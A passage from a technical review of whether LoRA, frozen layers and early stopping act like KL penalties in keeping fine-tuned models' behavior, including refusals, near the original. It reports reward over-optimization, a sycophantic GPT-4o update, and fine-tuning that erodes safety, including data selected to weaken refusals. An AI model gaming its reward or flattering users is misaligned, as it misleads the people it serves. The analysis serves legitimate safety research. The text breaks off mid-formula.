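# Architectural Constraints as Implicit Alignment Regularizers in Fine-Tuning

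## Divergence penalties and limits on what training can change

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that together turn a piece of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining sets the weights using an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them using a much smaller one, usually to make the model follow instructions or do a particular kind of work. The reference model is the model before a given round of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often changes more of the model's behavior than anyone intended. For example, a model that a company fine-tunes on its customer-service records may get worse at arithmetic, or may start to help with harmful requests that the reference model declined.

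Developers have two broad ways to keep a model close to its starting point. They can add a term to the training objective that lowers the model's score as its outputs drift from those of the reference model, or they can restrict the training itself by letting only some weights change or by ending the run early. Both are forms of regularization. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes explicit regularization, which practitioners deliberately add to the objective, from implicit regularization, which results from how the training works. Lambert's examples of implicit regularization come from reinforcement learning, but restricting which weights can change also fits the category, since it limits change without adding a term to the objective.

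### How fine-tuning changes a model

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts with a good response to each, and training raises the probability that the model gives to those responses. Write π(y|x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. Training then lowers the quantity

−E[ log π(y|x) ],

where E stands for the average over the collected pairs.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses rather than copying examples. A scoring rule grades them, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. The score may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, or from a reward model, a second network that has learned from human comparisons which responses people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made OpenAI's InstructGPT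 from GPT-3 in three steps. They used supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings for another 33,000, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000.

Both objectives average only over the training prompts, but the same weights serve every prompt. An adjustment that improves a summary can therefore also alter a translation, and neither objective measures the damage. InstructGPT shows that this damage can be large. On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 64.3. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 57.7, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 43.7. An unexpected answer format doesn't fully explain the drop, because the score also fell, from 69.8 to 52.0, when the prompt included worked examples.

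Lambert describes a starker case from a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues. They trained a model to navigate city streets using absolute directions such as north and east, then tested it with relative ones such as left and right. Before training, the model chose the correct step 80.8% of the time. That figure fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning but rose to 91.8% with reinforcement learning on the same task.

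Reinforcement learning can still go wrong despite that result. Its typical failure is reward over-optimization, in which the score on the trained reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to represent falls. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting because the model does improve at what the reward measures, but the reward measures the wrong thing. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so flattering that it praised a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Lambert notes that preference data that gives too much weight to supportive answers can reinforce such behavior.

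### The KL penalty

The usual explicit remedy relies on KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. For a fine-tuned model π and a reference model π₀, on a single prompt,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y.

Suppose the prompt is a harmful request and only two tokens exist, "Sorry" and "Sure". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the fine-tuned model to the reference model is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), which is −0.24 + 0.55, or 0.31. Two identical models would have a divergence of zero. Measured in the other direction, from the reference model to the fine-tuned one, the same change gives 0.23. If the reference model had given "Sure" a probability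 of only 0.01, the divergence in the first direction would be 1.18. That direction therefore penalizes fine-tuning most heavily for making responses likely that the reference model almost never gave.

A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and summing over all of them at every position takes a lot of memory. Most implementations therefore use only the token the model produced and compute log π(y) − log π₀(y). In the example, this gives 1.39 for "Sure" and −0.41 for "Sorry", and the average is again 0.31. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) notes that AlpacaFarm, an open-source toolkit for this kind of training, sets negative values to zero, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. The average in the example would then be 0.55, so two papers that report "KL" may be reporting different quantities.

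The KL penalty enters the objective as a subtraction. Training now looks for the model that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ),

where r is the reward and β is a number that the developer sets. In the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), β "prices movement away from the reference distribution". A large β keeps the model close to home, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

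Lambert derives the exact solution to this objective. The optimal model takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a badly designed reward gives 1 for "Sure" and 0 for "Sorry" in the two-token example. With β at 1, the probability of "Sure" rises from 0.10 to 0.23. With β at 0.5 it rises to 0.45, and with β at 0.1 it exceeds 0.999. The penalty therefore limits the effect of a bad reward without eliminating it, and it limits the effect very little when β is small relative to the scale of the rewards. The objective favors this solution, though actual training may not reach it.

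A more basic gap is that the penalty compares the two models only on training prompts and the responses the model generates to them. Ouyang and colleagues used the penalty in InstructGPT to limit over-optimization of the reward model, then tested whether strengthening it would also prevent the losses on reading tests. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β to 2.0, a hundred times the default. The losses remained, and the reward on held-out prompts dropped sharply. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked much better, and in the full-size model it brought the few-shot SQuAD score back to 69.9. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data is critical. The most likely explanation is that the extra text covers kinds of input missing from the customer prompts, though their experiment does not isolate that cause.

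Most reinforcement learning from human feedback still uses a divergence penalty, according to the November 2026 edition of Lambert's book. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped it, including those of Magistral and Skywork OR-1. Their training runs are longer, and they use programs that check answers, which are harder to exploit than learned reward models. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), however, describes removing the penalty as "often unwise" because it helps prevent incoherent text, but acknowledges that the penalty also holds back training that needs to move far from the starting point.

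### Limits on the training itself

An adapter is a small set of new trainable weights that a developer adds to a model while the original weights stay fixed. Early adapters were extra layers between the existing ones. The best-known design today is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheaper alternative to full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change. Much of a language model consists of large grids of weights, or matrices, that multiply whatever passes through them. LoRA leaves such a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

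W + (α/r)BA.

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank r is 8, then B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Together, A and B have 65,536 trainable numbers, which is 0.39% of the 16,777,216 in W. The constant α scales the change to W. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model is initially identical to the reference model.

The rank in LoRA limits how many independent directions the change can have. The matrix A compresses the 4,096 incoming numbers to 8, and B expands those 8 back to 4,096. Any input that A compresses to zero produces the same output as before. But the product BA is a full matrix, so adding it to W can change nearly all of W's 16.8 million entries.

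Hu and colleagues designed LoRA to reduce the cost of training while matching the performance of full fine-tuning, not to improve safety. It cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and it generally performs as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, the documentation of a commercial fine-tuning service, reports that LoRA equals full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks, and in supervised training on small and medium datasets. LoRA falls behind when the data exceeds what the adapter can hold, but Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that an adapter has enough capacity for datasets of the size usual in post-training. A low rank may therefore not block unwanted learning, since an adapter with room for the intended lesson presumably has room for some unintended ones.

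A simpler method is to freeze some layers in the stack through which a model processes text, so that training does not change their weights. Hu and colleagues report a GPT-2 baseline that trains only the last two layers. A frozen layer can still produce different outputs after training if an earlier layer has changed, because it then receives different inputs.

A sparse update changes only a small share of the individual weights. One way to impose this is to train only the biases, the constants that a network adds after each multiplication. In results cited by Hu and colleagues, training the biases of RoBERTa, about 0.1 million of its 125 million parameters, gave an average score of 85.2 on eight language tests, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning. Researchers also call an update sparse when they find that most weights have the same values after training as before, even though nothing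 restricted which weights could change.

Early stopping means ending a run, or returning to a saved checkpoint, before training has fully optimized its objective. Its effect depends on the signal used to decide when to stop. During InstructGPT's supervised stage, error on held-out examples began to rise after one pass through the data, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for sixteen passes because reward model scores and human ratings were still improving. Stopping when the held-out error rose would have ended training much sooner and left the model closer to its starting point.

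Fine-tuning can use both these limits and a divergence penalty. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) combines rank-16 LoRA on the attention layers of a Mistral model with a KL penalty against the starting checkpoint.

### Weights and outputs

A fine-tuning method can limit which weights move, how far they move, or how far the model's outputs move. The KL penalty restrains how far the outputs move on the prompts used in training. LoRA, frozen layers and sparse updates limit which weights can move and in what pattern. Early stopping mainly limits how far the weights move, because it caps the number of training steps.

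Restricting which weights move does not necessarily keep the movement small. According to Thinking Machines, LoRA needs a learning rate (the size of each training step) about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The multiplier α/r also varies between projects, and is 2 in the medical model and 8 in the experiments of Sun, Gupta and Iyyer. A description such as "we used LoRA" therefore does not show how far the weights moved.

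The size of a change in the weights also doesn't determine how much the outputs change. Swapping two internal units of a network, along with all their connections, changes many weights but leaves every output the same. A small adjustment to the right weights can switch a model from refusing a request ("Sorry") to complying with it ("Sure"). Mathematical bounds relate weight changes to output changes under certain assumptions, but they are loose enough that researchers have to measure both.

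Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a predictor of forgetting, the loss of abilities or behavior outside the fine-tuning task. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tested each copy on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a small network to classify images of digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. The best predictor was the KL divergence from the reference model, measured on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. Neither the size nor the sparsity of the weight change tracked forgetting consistently.

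In the toy network, it was also possible to work out which correct labels would move the outputs least. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which is fairly strong evidence that the shift in outputs matters more than the choice of algorithm. The divergence was measured from the reference model to the fine-tuned one, the opposite order from the usual penalty.

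*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between the same divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. A linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation, and in some comparisons a larger divergence did not accompany more forgetting. Each estimate used only 100 examples, so noise may partly explain the weaker correlation. Divergence in outputs still seems to predict forgetting better than changes in weights do, but not well enough for a developer to infer the amount of forgetting from it alone.

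People also hope that fine-tuning preserves a model's refusal of harmful requests, which none of the six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* tests. Researchers measure this with the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. They also test for emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code. The average divergence can easily stay small despite such changes. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the probability of "Sure" on those prompts rises from 0.01 to 0.4, and nothing else changes. The divergence on the harmful prompts is 1.18, as before, but the average over all prompts is about 0.001.

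Sun, Gupta and Iyyer conjecture that LoRA regularizes implicitly, because freezing most of a model discourages large deviations from the reference model "in parameter space". Users, however, see only the model's outputs, on prompts the developer may never have seen. When does a limit on the weights have the same effect as a penalty on the outputs?

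## Theory of how limits on weight change affect behavior

A limit on the weights can act like a penalty on the outputs if it keeps the weights near their starting values and if weights that stay near those values produce outputs close to the original ones. For early stopping, theory supports the first condition fairly well in simple models. Whether the second holds depends on which weights move and which prompts a user sends.

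### Early stopping as a penalty on distance

Take a model with a single weight w that starts at w₀, and a loss shaped like a parabola with its lowest point at w*:

L(w) = ½λ(w − w*)².

The curvature λ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of w*. The slope at w is λ(w − w*), and gradient descent moves the weight against the slope with step size η. Each step therefore multiplies the remaining distance to w* by 1 − ηλ. After t steps, the weight has covered this fraction of its path:

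1 − (1 − ηλ)^t.

Now suppose that training runs to completion, but with an added penalty of ½a(w − w₀)² for leaving the starting point. This is an L2 penalty, and statisticians call the resulting fit ridge regression. The best weight lies where the two slopes cancel, λ(w − w*) + a(w − w₀) = 0. Rearranging gives the fraction of the path that ridge covers:

λ/(λ + a).

When λ is small, the early-stopping fraction is close to ηtλ and the ridge fraction is close to λ/a. These approximations are equal if a = 1/(ηt), so a longer run corresponds to a weaker penalty.

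If the loss is quadratic in many weights, one can rotate the axes so that the directions don't interact. Each direction then has its own curvature and follows the same two formulas. For η = 0.01 and t = 100, the matching penalty is a = 1.

| Curvature λ | Path covered by early stopping | Path covered by ridge, a = 1 | Penalty that matches early stopping exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.997% | 90.9% | 0.0003 |
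| 1 | 63.4% | 50.0% | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.995% | 0.990% | 0.995 |

Ridge and early stopping match very closely in the flat direction, where neither moves the weights far. The gap between them is widest, at about 20 percentage points, for curvatures near 2.5. It narrows to 9 points at a curvature of 10, but ridge still holds back a meaningful part of the change there, while early stopping holds back almost none.

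The last column comes from an exact result in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018), which proves that when gradient descent on a least-squares problem starts from zero, the weights after every step solve a problem with a quadratic penalty. The penalty in each direction is λ/((1 − ηλ)^(−t) − 1), which shrinks as the curvature λ grows, so no single value of *a* reproduces it in every direction.

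In fine-tuning, λ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss along a given direction in weight space. Early stopping therefore protects directions that barely affect the loss on the new data, and gives little protection to directions that affect it strongly. If a model's refusals depend on a direction with a curvature of 10, a run of 100 steps changes them almost as much as a run of 10,000 would.

Ali and colleagues also find that the expected squared error of early stopping is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge when the penalty equals the inverse of the training time. If the true weights have no preferred direction and each method uses its best setting, the ratio falls to between 1 and 1.22. However, two fits can be equally accurate and still differ from each other. For models with many weights, *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) reports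 that the best L2 penalty can come close to the statistical optimum, while the best stopping time reaches it only in degenerate cases.

Real training runs vary the step size, usually lowering it toward the end. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) shows that early stopping is still equivalent to a direction-by-direction penalty under practically any schedule. If the steps are so large that a weight overshoots w*, the equivalent penalty can be negative, so that it favors distance from the start. The paper also proves that gradient descent can reproduce ordinary ridge exactly, but each direction needs its own learning rate. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, adapts the step for each weight, but not along the rotated directions in which the match would hold.

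The choice of optimizer also matters because it affects which penalty early stopping resembles. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) connects early-stopped gradient descent to ridge regression, and early-stopped mirror descent to a penalty called a Bregman divergence. Mirror descent methods measure the length of a step by something other than straight-line distance. KL divergence is a Bregman divergence between probability distributions, so early stopping could in principle imitate a KL penalty. But the optimizer would have to measure its steps in output probabilities, and standard optimizers measure them in weights.

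Language models train on a logarithmic loss, which is closer to logistic regression than to least squares. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) bounds the mismatch between early stopping and a weight penalty for any smooth convex loss (one without separate valleys). If training starts from zero and a = 1/(ηt), the early-stopped and penalized weights point at most 45 degrees apart, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. When a logistic model can classify its training data perfectly, both sets of weights keep growing as t increases, and their directions converge. The distance between them can still grow without limit, as the paper shows with a dataset of two examples, although the growth rate it guarantees is extremely slow.

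The resemblance between an L2 penalty and early stopping weakens further in neural networks, whose training losses are not convex. In *Regularization-wise double descent*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) trained a small two-layer network on noisy data. As they relaxed an L2 penalty, the test error fell, rose and fell again. When they instead trained for longer without a penalty, the error did not fall a second time. In a five-layer image classifier, the error fell twice in both cases, but only the penalty curve had its best accuracy at two separate settings. Their penalty pulled the weights toward zero from a random start, so the result transfers imperfectly to fine-tuning, where the starting weights already encode a working model.

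When the penalty implied by a training choice cannot be derived algebraically, one can try to estimate it. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the trained weights minimize the loss plus some unknown penalty. At such a minimum, the slope of the penalty must cancel the slope of the loss, which can be computed. The method fits the strength of a candidate penalty to make the slopes cancel as nearly as possible. For the middle row of the table above, the fitted strength is 0.58. Rudoler and colleagues recover the known quadratic penalty of early stopping in linear regression and also estimate the L2 effect of dropout (randomly switching off units during training) in deep networks. The same approach might work for an adapter. They caution that a good fit does not prove that the penalty would reproduce the original model, and that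 when it does, the equivalence holds on the training set. This limits what the method can show about safety, which depends on prompts outside that set.

### How a change in weights becomes a change in outputs

Suppose that some limit does keep the weights close to their starting values θ₀, and write Δθ for the change. The KL divergence between the reference model and the fine-tuned one is zero when Δθ is zero. It can never be negative, so its slope at that point is zero as well. The leading term for small changes is therefore quadratic:

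KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of log π(y|x) with respect to the weights. The average is over prompts x and the responses y that the reference model gives to them. A weight has a large diagonal entry in F if a small change to it strongly changes the log-probabilities of those responses. The approximation is the same for both directions of KL divergence.

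In a model with two weights and F = diag(100, 0.01), a step of 0.1 in the first weight produces a divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. A step of 1 in the second weight produces a divergence of ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005, a hundred times less, even though the step is ten times longer. Capping the distance moved also caps the divergence, but that cap depends on the largest eigenvalue of F. In this example, moving a total distance of 0.1 could produce a divergence anywhere from 0.00005 to 0.5. Computing all of F is infeasible for a model with billions of weights, and F changes with the prompts used to compute the average.

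The approximation also gets worse as changes grow. The model in the earlier example can answer a harmful request only with "Sorry" or "Sure". If its only weight is the log-odds of "Sure", then F is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "Sure".

| Change in p | Quadratic estimate | Exact KL, reference to fine-tuned | Exact KL, fine-tuned to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
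| 0.01 to 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 1.18 |

The estimate is worst for the model that was most confident in its refusal. When the probability of complying is near zero, small weight changes barely affect it, so the Fisher matrix F is small and can't be used to predict the effect of a larger change. Theories built on F describe the start of a change in behavior much better than a complete reversal.

Training few weights or using a low-rank update does not bound the divergence. In the two-weight model, freezing the second weight halves the number of trainable parameters, but the weight with the larger effect on divergence can still change freely. A rank-1 LoRA update has the form s·uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length one and s can be any number. Doubling s quadruples the approximate divergence but leaves the rank at 1. The size of the update depends on the learning rate, the number of steps,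 the data and any explicit penalty.

A low-rank update can even change the outputs for inputs that full fine-tuning would not affect. Suppose a weight matrix receives two numbers, and the task input is (1, 0) while an unrelated input is (0, 1). The first gradient descent step of full fine-tuning on the task input changes only the weights that multiply the first number, so the output for the unrelated input stays the same. In a rank-1 adapter with A = (1, 1), A maps both inputs to the same value, so the first step changes both outputs by the same amount.

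That choice of A is extreme. With a random A of rank 8 and thousands of input dimensions, the spillover onto an unrelated input of the same norm would typically be about a third as large as the intended change, and could have either sign. This calculation covers one layer, one training step and inputs that don't overlap, whereas inputs inside a real model do. It still gives reason to doubt that a low-rank change must have narrow effects.

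### Penalizing outputs or penalizing weights

The best possible model under the KL-penalized objective reweights the reference model's responses by their rewards. In symbols, it is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses. To check the formula, one can rewrite the objective in terms of π*. It becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The model being trained appears only in the second term, which is highest, at zero, when π equals π*.

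At this optimum, if the rewards on a prompt differ by at most R, no response can become more or less likely by a factor greater than exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.5, that factor is about 7.4, so a response that the reference model gives once in a million tries would appear fewer than eight times in a million. The bound covers only the prompts to which the objective applies.

The closest counterpart for weights is L2-SP, an L2 penalty toward the starting point. It minimizes

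L(θ) + (a/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖².

L2-SP pulls the weights toward their starting values, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them toward zero. It requires a stored copy of the starting weights, but no prompts and no second model to run. There is no general formula for a network's L2-SP optimum, but for a quadratic loss it is the ridge solution. Along each eigenvector of the Hessian, this solution lies λ/(λ + a) of the way from the starting weights to the unpenalized optimum, where λ is the curvature in that direction and a is the penalty strength.

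For small changes, the KL penalty is also a quadratic penalty on the weights, with F setting its strength in each direction. If the task's curvature matrix and F have the same eigenvectors, training with this penalty moves the weights a fraction λ/(λ + βf) of the way to the task optimum along each eigenvector, where λ is the task's curvature and f is the Fisher value in that direction. In the earlier two-weight model, F = diag(100, 0.01). If the task has a curvature of 1 in both directions and its optimum lies 0.1 away in each, L2-SP with a = 1 lets both weights move halfway to the optimum, which produces a divergence of 0.125. The KL penalty with β = 1 lets the sensitive weight move 1% of the way and the other weight 99%, which produces a divergence of 0.0001. L2-SP with a = 100 would restrict the sensitive weight just as tightly, but it would also limit the other weight to 1%.

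*A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that even the best uniform penalty on weight change can produce an error arbitrarily many times larger than that of a penalty tuned for each direction. The paper studies a linear model that learns a sequence of tasks, with a penalty at each stage on distance from the weights learned so far. In the worst case there are two tasks and two weights. The earlier task determines the first weight precisely and the second poorly, and the later task does the reverse. A uniform penalty would have to be strong to preserve the first weight and weak to let the model learn the second.

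The best penalty in Zhao and colleagues' analysis weights each direction mainly by how much information the earlier data provided about it. In linear regression, this means weighting by the Fisher matrix of the earlier tasks, the idea behind elastic weight consolidation, an established method for reducing forgetting. Their simulations used 20 tasks, 200 weights and 150 examples per task. When the tasks emphasized different directions, error under the uniform penalty stayed roughly constant as tasks accumulated, while the weighted penalty approached the accuracy of a model fitted to all the data at once.

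The early-stopping result also extends to this setting. Starting from the previous weights and stopping early is exactly equivalent to penalizing movement away from those weights, provided the penalty can vary by direction. Plain early stopping and plain L2-SP therefore differ in general. The analysis assumes that one set of true weights suits every task. Fine-tuning data that rewards compliance with harmful requests violates that assumption, because the new task and the old behavior require different weights.

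Weighting by F helps only if F is computed on the right prompts. Suppose both directions have a Fisher value of 1 on the task prompts, but the first has a value of 100 on harmful requests. With a KL penalty computed on the task prompts and β = 1, fine-tuning then moves the weights half the path in both directions. L2-SP gave exactly the same movement, so behavior on harmful requests changes by the same 0.125. The KL penalty loses its advantage because its average leaves out the prompts that would reveal the sensitive direction.

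### Whether drift from safe behavior is inevitable

The calculations so far don't show which way ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights. An update in a random direction would hardly ever matter, because with n weights and d sensitive directions, only about d/n of its squared length would lie in the sensitive directions. For 1,000 sensitive directions and 3 billion weights, that is one part in three million. Yet fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation and concludes that under certain conditions the damage is "structurally inevitable".

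Springer and colleagues treat alignment as a set of skills, such as refusing harmful requests. Each skill has its own prompts and its own ideal distribution of responses. The loss of a skill is the drop in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses. Assuming that the reference model already matches the ideal distribution exactly, they prove that this loss equals the KL divergence from the reference model to the fine-tuned one, averaged over the prompts for that skill. A penalty computed on task prompts averages over different prompts, so it can stay low while the loss of the skill grows. The equality is idealized, since no released model refuses perfectly, but in an appendix they derive the later results from a weaker assumption about local curvature.

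Their alignment instability condition has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Nearly all the curvature of the Fisher matrix for the skill lies in a few directions.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
- **Curvature coupling.** As training proceeds, the gradient turns toward them, at a rate of at least γ.

A model with two weights shows how these combine. Let u be a task weight and v a weight that controls refusals, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be

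½(u − 1)² + cuv + ½v².

Training moves only u at first, because the gradient for v is zero. As u grows, the term cuv creates a gradient for v. Early in training, u is close to t, the training time, and v is close to −ct²/2. This is the quadratic drift in the theory of Springer and colleagues. The divergence on harmful requests grows with the square of v, and so with the fourth power of t. If the Fisher value for v is 100 and c is 0.1, the divergence is about 0.125t⁴.

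Under a fourth-power law, doubling the length of a short fine-tuning run multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues use this to explain why safety can seem to fail suddenly. The law also supports early stopping, since halving the length of a short run would remove fifteen-sixteenths of the damage. It also implies that defenses that keep updates out of the sensitive directions identified at the start may fail later unless they track those directions as they shift.

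The claim that drift is inevitable is harder to defend than the claim that it can happen. In the two-weight model, v never moves if c is zero. The theorem assumes the coupling, so it cannot show that real tasks have it. Springer and colleagues never measure γ in a language model, because the calculation takes too much computation. Their lower bound on the drift is roughly γt²/2 − εt, minus a term of order t³, where ε is the small overlap present at the start. The bound is informative only after t exceeds about 2ε/γ and before the t³ term takes over. When they allow the sensitive directions to rotate during training, the result also requires the coupling to outweigh the rotation.

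The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap. It combines the drift with the quadratic approximation to KL divergence, whose error is of order t³. For short runs, t³ is larger than t⁴ (0.001 versus 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so the proven lower bound can be negative exactly where the law should apply. A repair looks possible when the initial overlap is exactly zero, because KL divergence cannot be negative, which rules out a t³ term along the path. But other terms of order t⁴ would remain and could offset the drift. The fourth power is a plausible description of how damage begins, but the published proof does not establish it as a lower bound.

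The experiments address a different part of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe responses, after compressing each weight matrix to 4,096 dimensions, and found that a few directions dominate. Some of that concentration is due to the sample size, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero directions. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the models' responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

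| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 math problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky advice about money | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
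| Poor medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The paper states that "all fine-tuning increases harmfulness", but two of the LLaMA runs with LoRA scored 1.10, against 1.11 before any training. Those runs contradict the claim that the increase is inevitable in the everyday sense, but they do not refute the theorem, because γ may be small for those tasks. They also do not show that LoRA protects refusals. LoRA used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, which is low for an adapter, so LLaMA's weights may not have changed much. On the harmful requests and the risky financial advice, the same rank-64 setup produced higher harmfulness scores than full fine-tuning in both models.

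To predict the damage, Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, from the finished update. In full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. It missed the 100 instructions selected to weaken safety, which raised LLaMA's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70. Computing the score requires the trained weights, so it can flag a model before a safety test but not before training. It also uses only the overall weight change, so it does not show whether the overlap developed as the update gradually turned or was there at the first step.

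For LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that adapters introduce new dominant directions into the weight matrices, so a Fisher matrix computed before training becomes a poor guide. They also suggest that the restricted form of the update may strengthen the curvature coupling. They did not test either explanation directly.

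## Reward-training experiments on replacing the KL penalty

The claim that LoRA can replace the KL penalty came out of an effort to save hardware. Sun and colleagues wanted to run reinforcement learning on LLaMA 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The AlpacaFarm toolkit needed eight large GPUs for this, but they had only two. They made the training fit on two by using rank-8 adapters on the attention layers. When they also removed the KL penalty, the model's score went up slightly.

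### The original result

The experiment started from AlpacaFarm's supervised model and reward model, then ran PPO (proximal policy optimization, the algorithm behind InstructGPT) on 20,000 instructions. A pool of OpenAI models compared each trained model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won. A separate test measured what share of the individual facts in each model's biographies of 183 people were correct.

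| Training | Penalty | Win rate | Facts correct | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | – | 37.0% | 39.7% | 19.3 |
| PPO, full fine-tuning | KL | 46.7% | 34.5% | 37.1 |
| PPO, LoRA | KL | 47.5% | 39.4% | 26.7 |
| PPO, LoRA | Jensen–Shannon | 49.8% | 38.2% | 30.7 |
| PPO, LoRA | None | 48.2% | 38.4% | 33.9 |

Each LoRA win rate is averaged over three runs, with a standard error of 0.1 to 0.3 points. The KL penalty therefore brought no benefit on this test. The Jensen–Shannon penalty, which measures how far each model is from the midpoint between the two, gave the best win rate, so some form of penalty may still have helped.

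Training only a rank-8 adapter did not keep the outputs close to the reference model. Sun and colleagues computed the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary for 28,000 tokens, and it rose throughout training in every configuration. By step 180, it was about six times as high without a penalty as with the standard KL penalty. Win rates were best at a divergence of 0.05 to 0.12 per token and dropped significantly beyond that. The trained reward kept rising with the square root of the divergence until the divergence reached about 0.16. Between 0.12 and 0.16, the reward was probably still rising while the answers were getting worse, which is reward over-optimization.

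The scale of the update also mattered. At the same rank, the win rate was about 6 points lower with α at 1 than with α at 64.

The biographies are the best evidence that LoRA preserved something from the original model. Full fine-tuning cut the share of correct facts by 5.2 points, while LoRA with the KL penalty cut it by only 0.3. Length may explain part of this difference, because the fully fine-tuned model wrote much longer biographies. But length can't easily explain all of it, since LoRA without a penalty wrote nearly as many facts and still got 38.4% of them right. Removing the penalty did raise the number of false statements per biography from about 16 to about 21, which the win rate doesn't show.

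These results don't show that LoRA replaced the KL penalty, because the experiment lacks a run of full fine-tuning without the penalty. If that run had also reached a 48% win rate, the penalty would have been unnecessary with or without an adapter. Sun and colleagues call this comparison critical to their hypothesis but say they could not afford it. Their one full fine-tuning result is also an imperfect control, because it comes from a checkpoint released by AlpacaFarm and trained for the equivalent of 40 steps, whereas the LoRA models trained for 100.

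### What the penalty does to true quality

Whether LoRA can replace the KL penalty depends on what the penalty achieves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this using a 6-billion-parameter reward model, in place of human judgment, to supply the "true" scores. Smaller reward models learned from its preference labels, and PPO then trained language models against these smaller models, so the trained reward and the true reward could be tracked in the same run.

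Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. During reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

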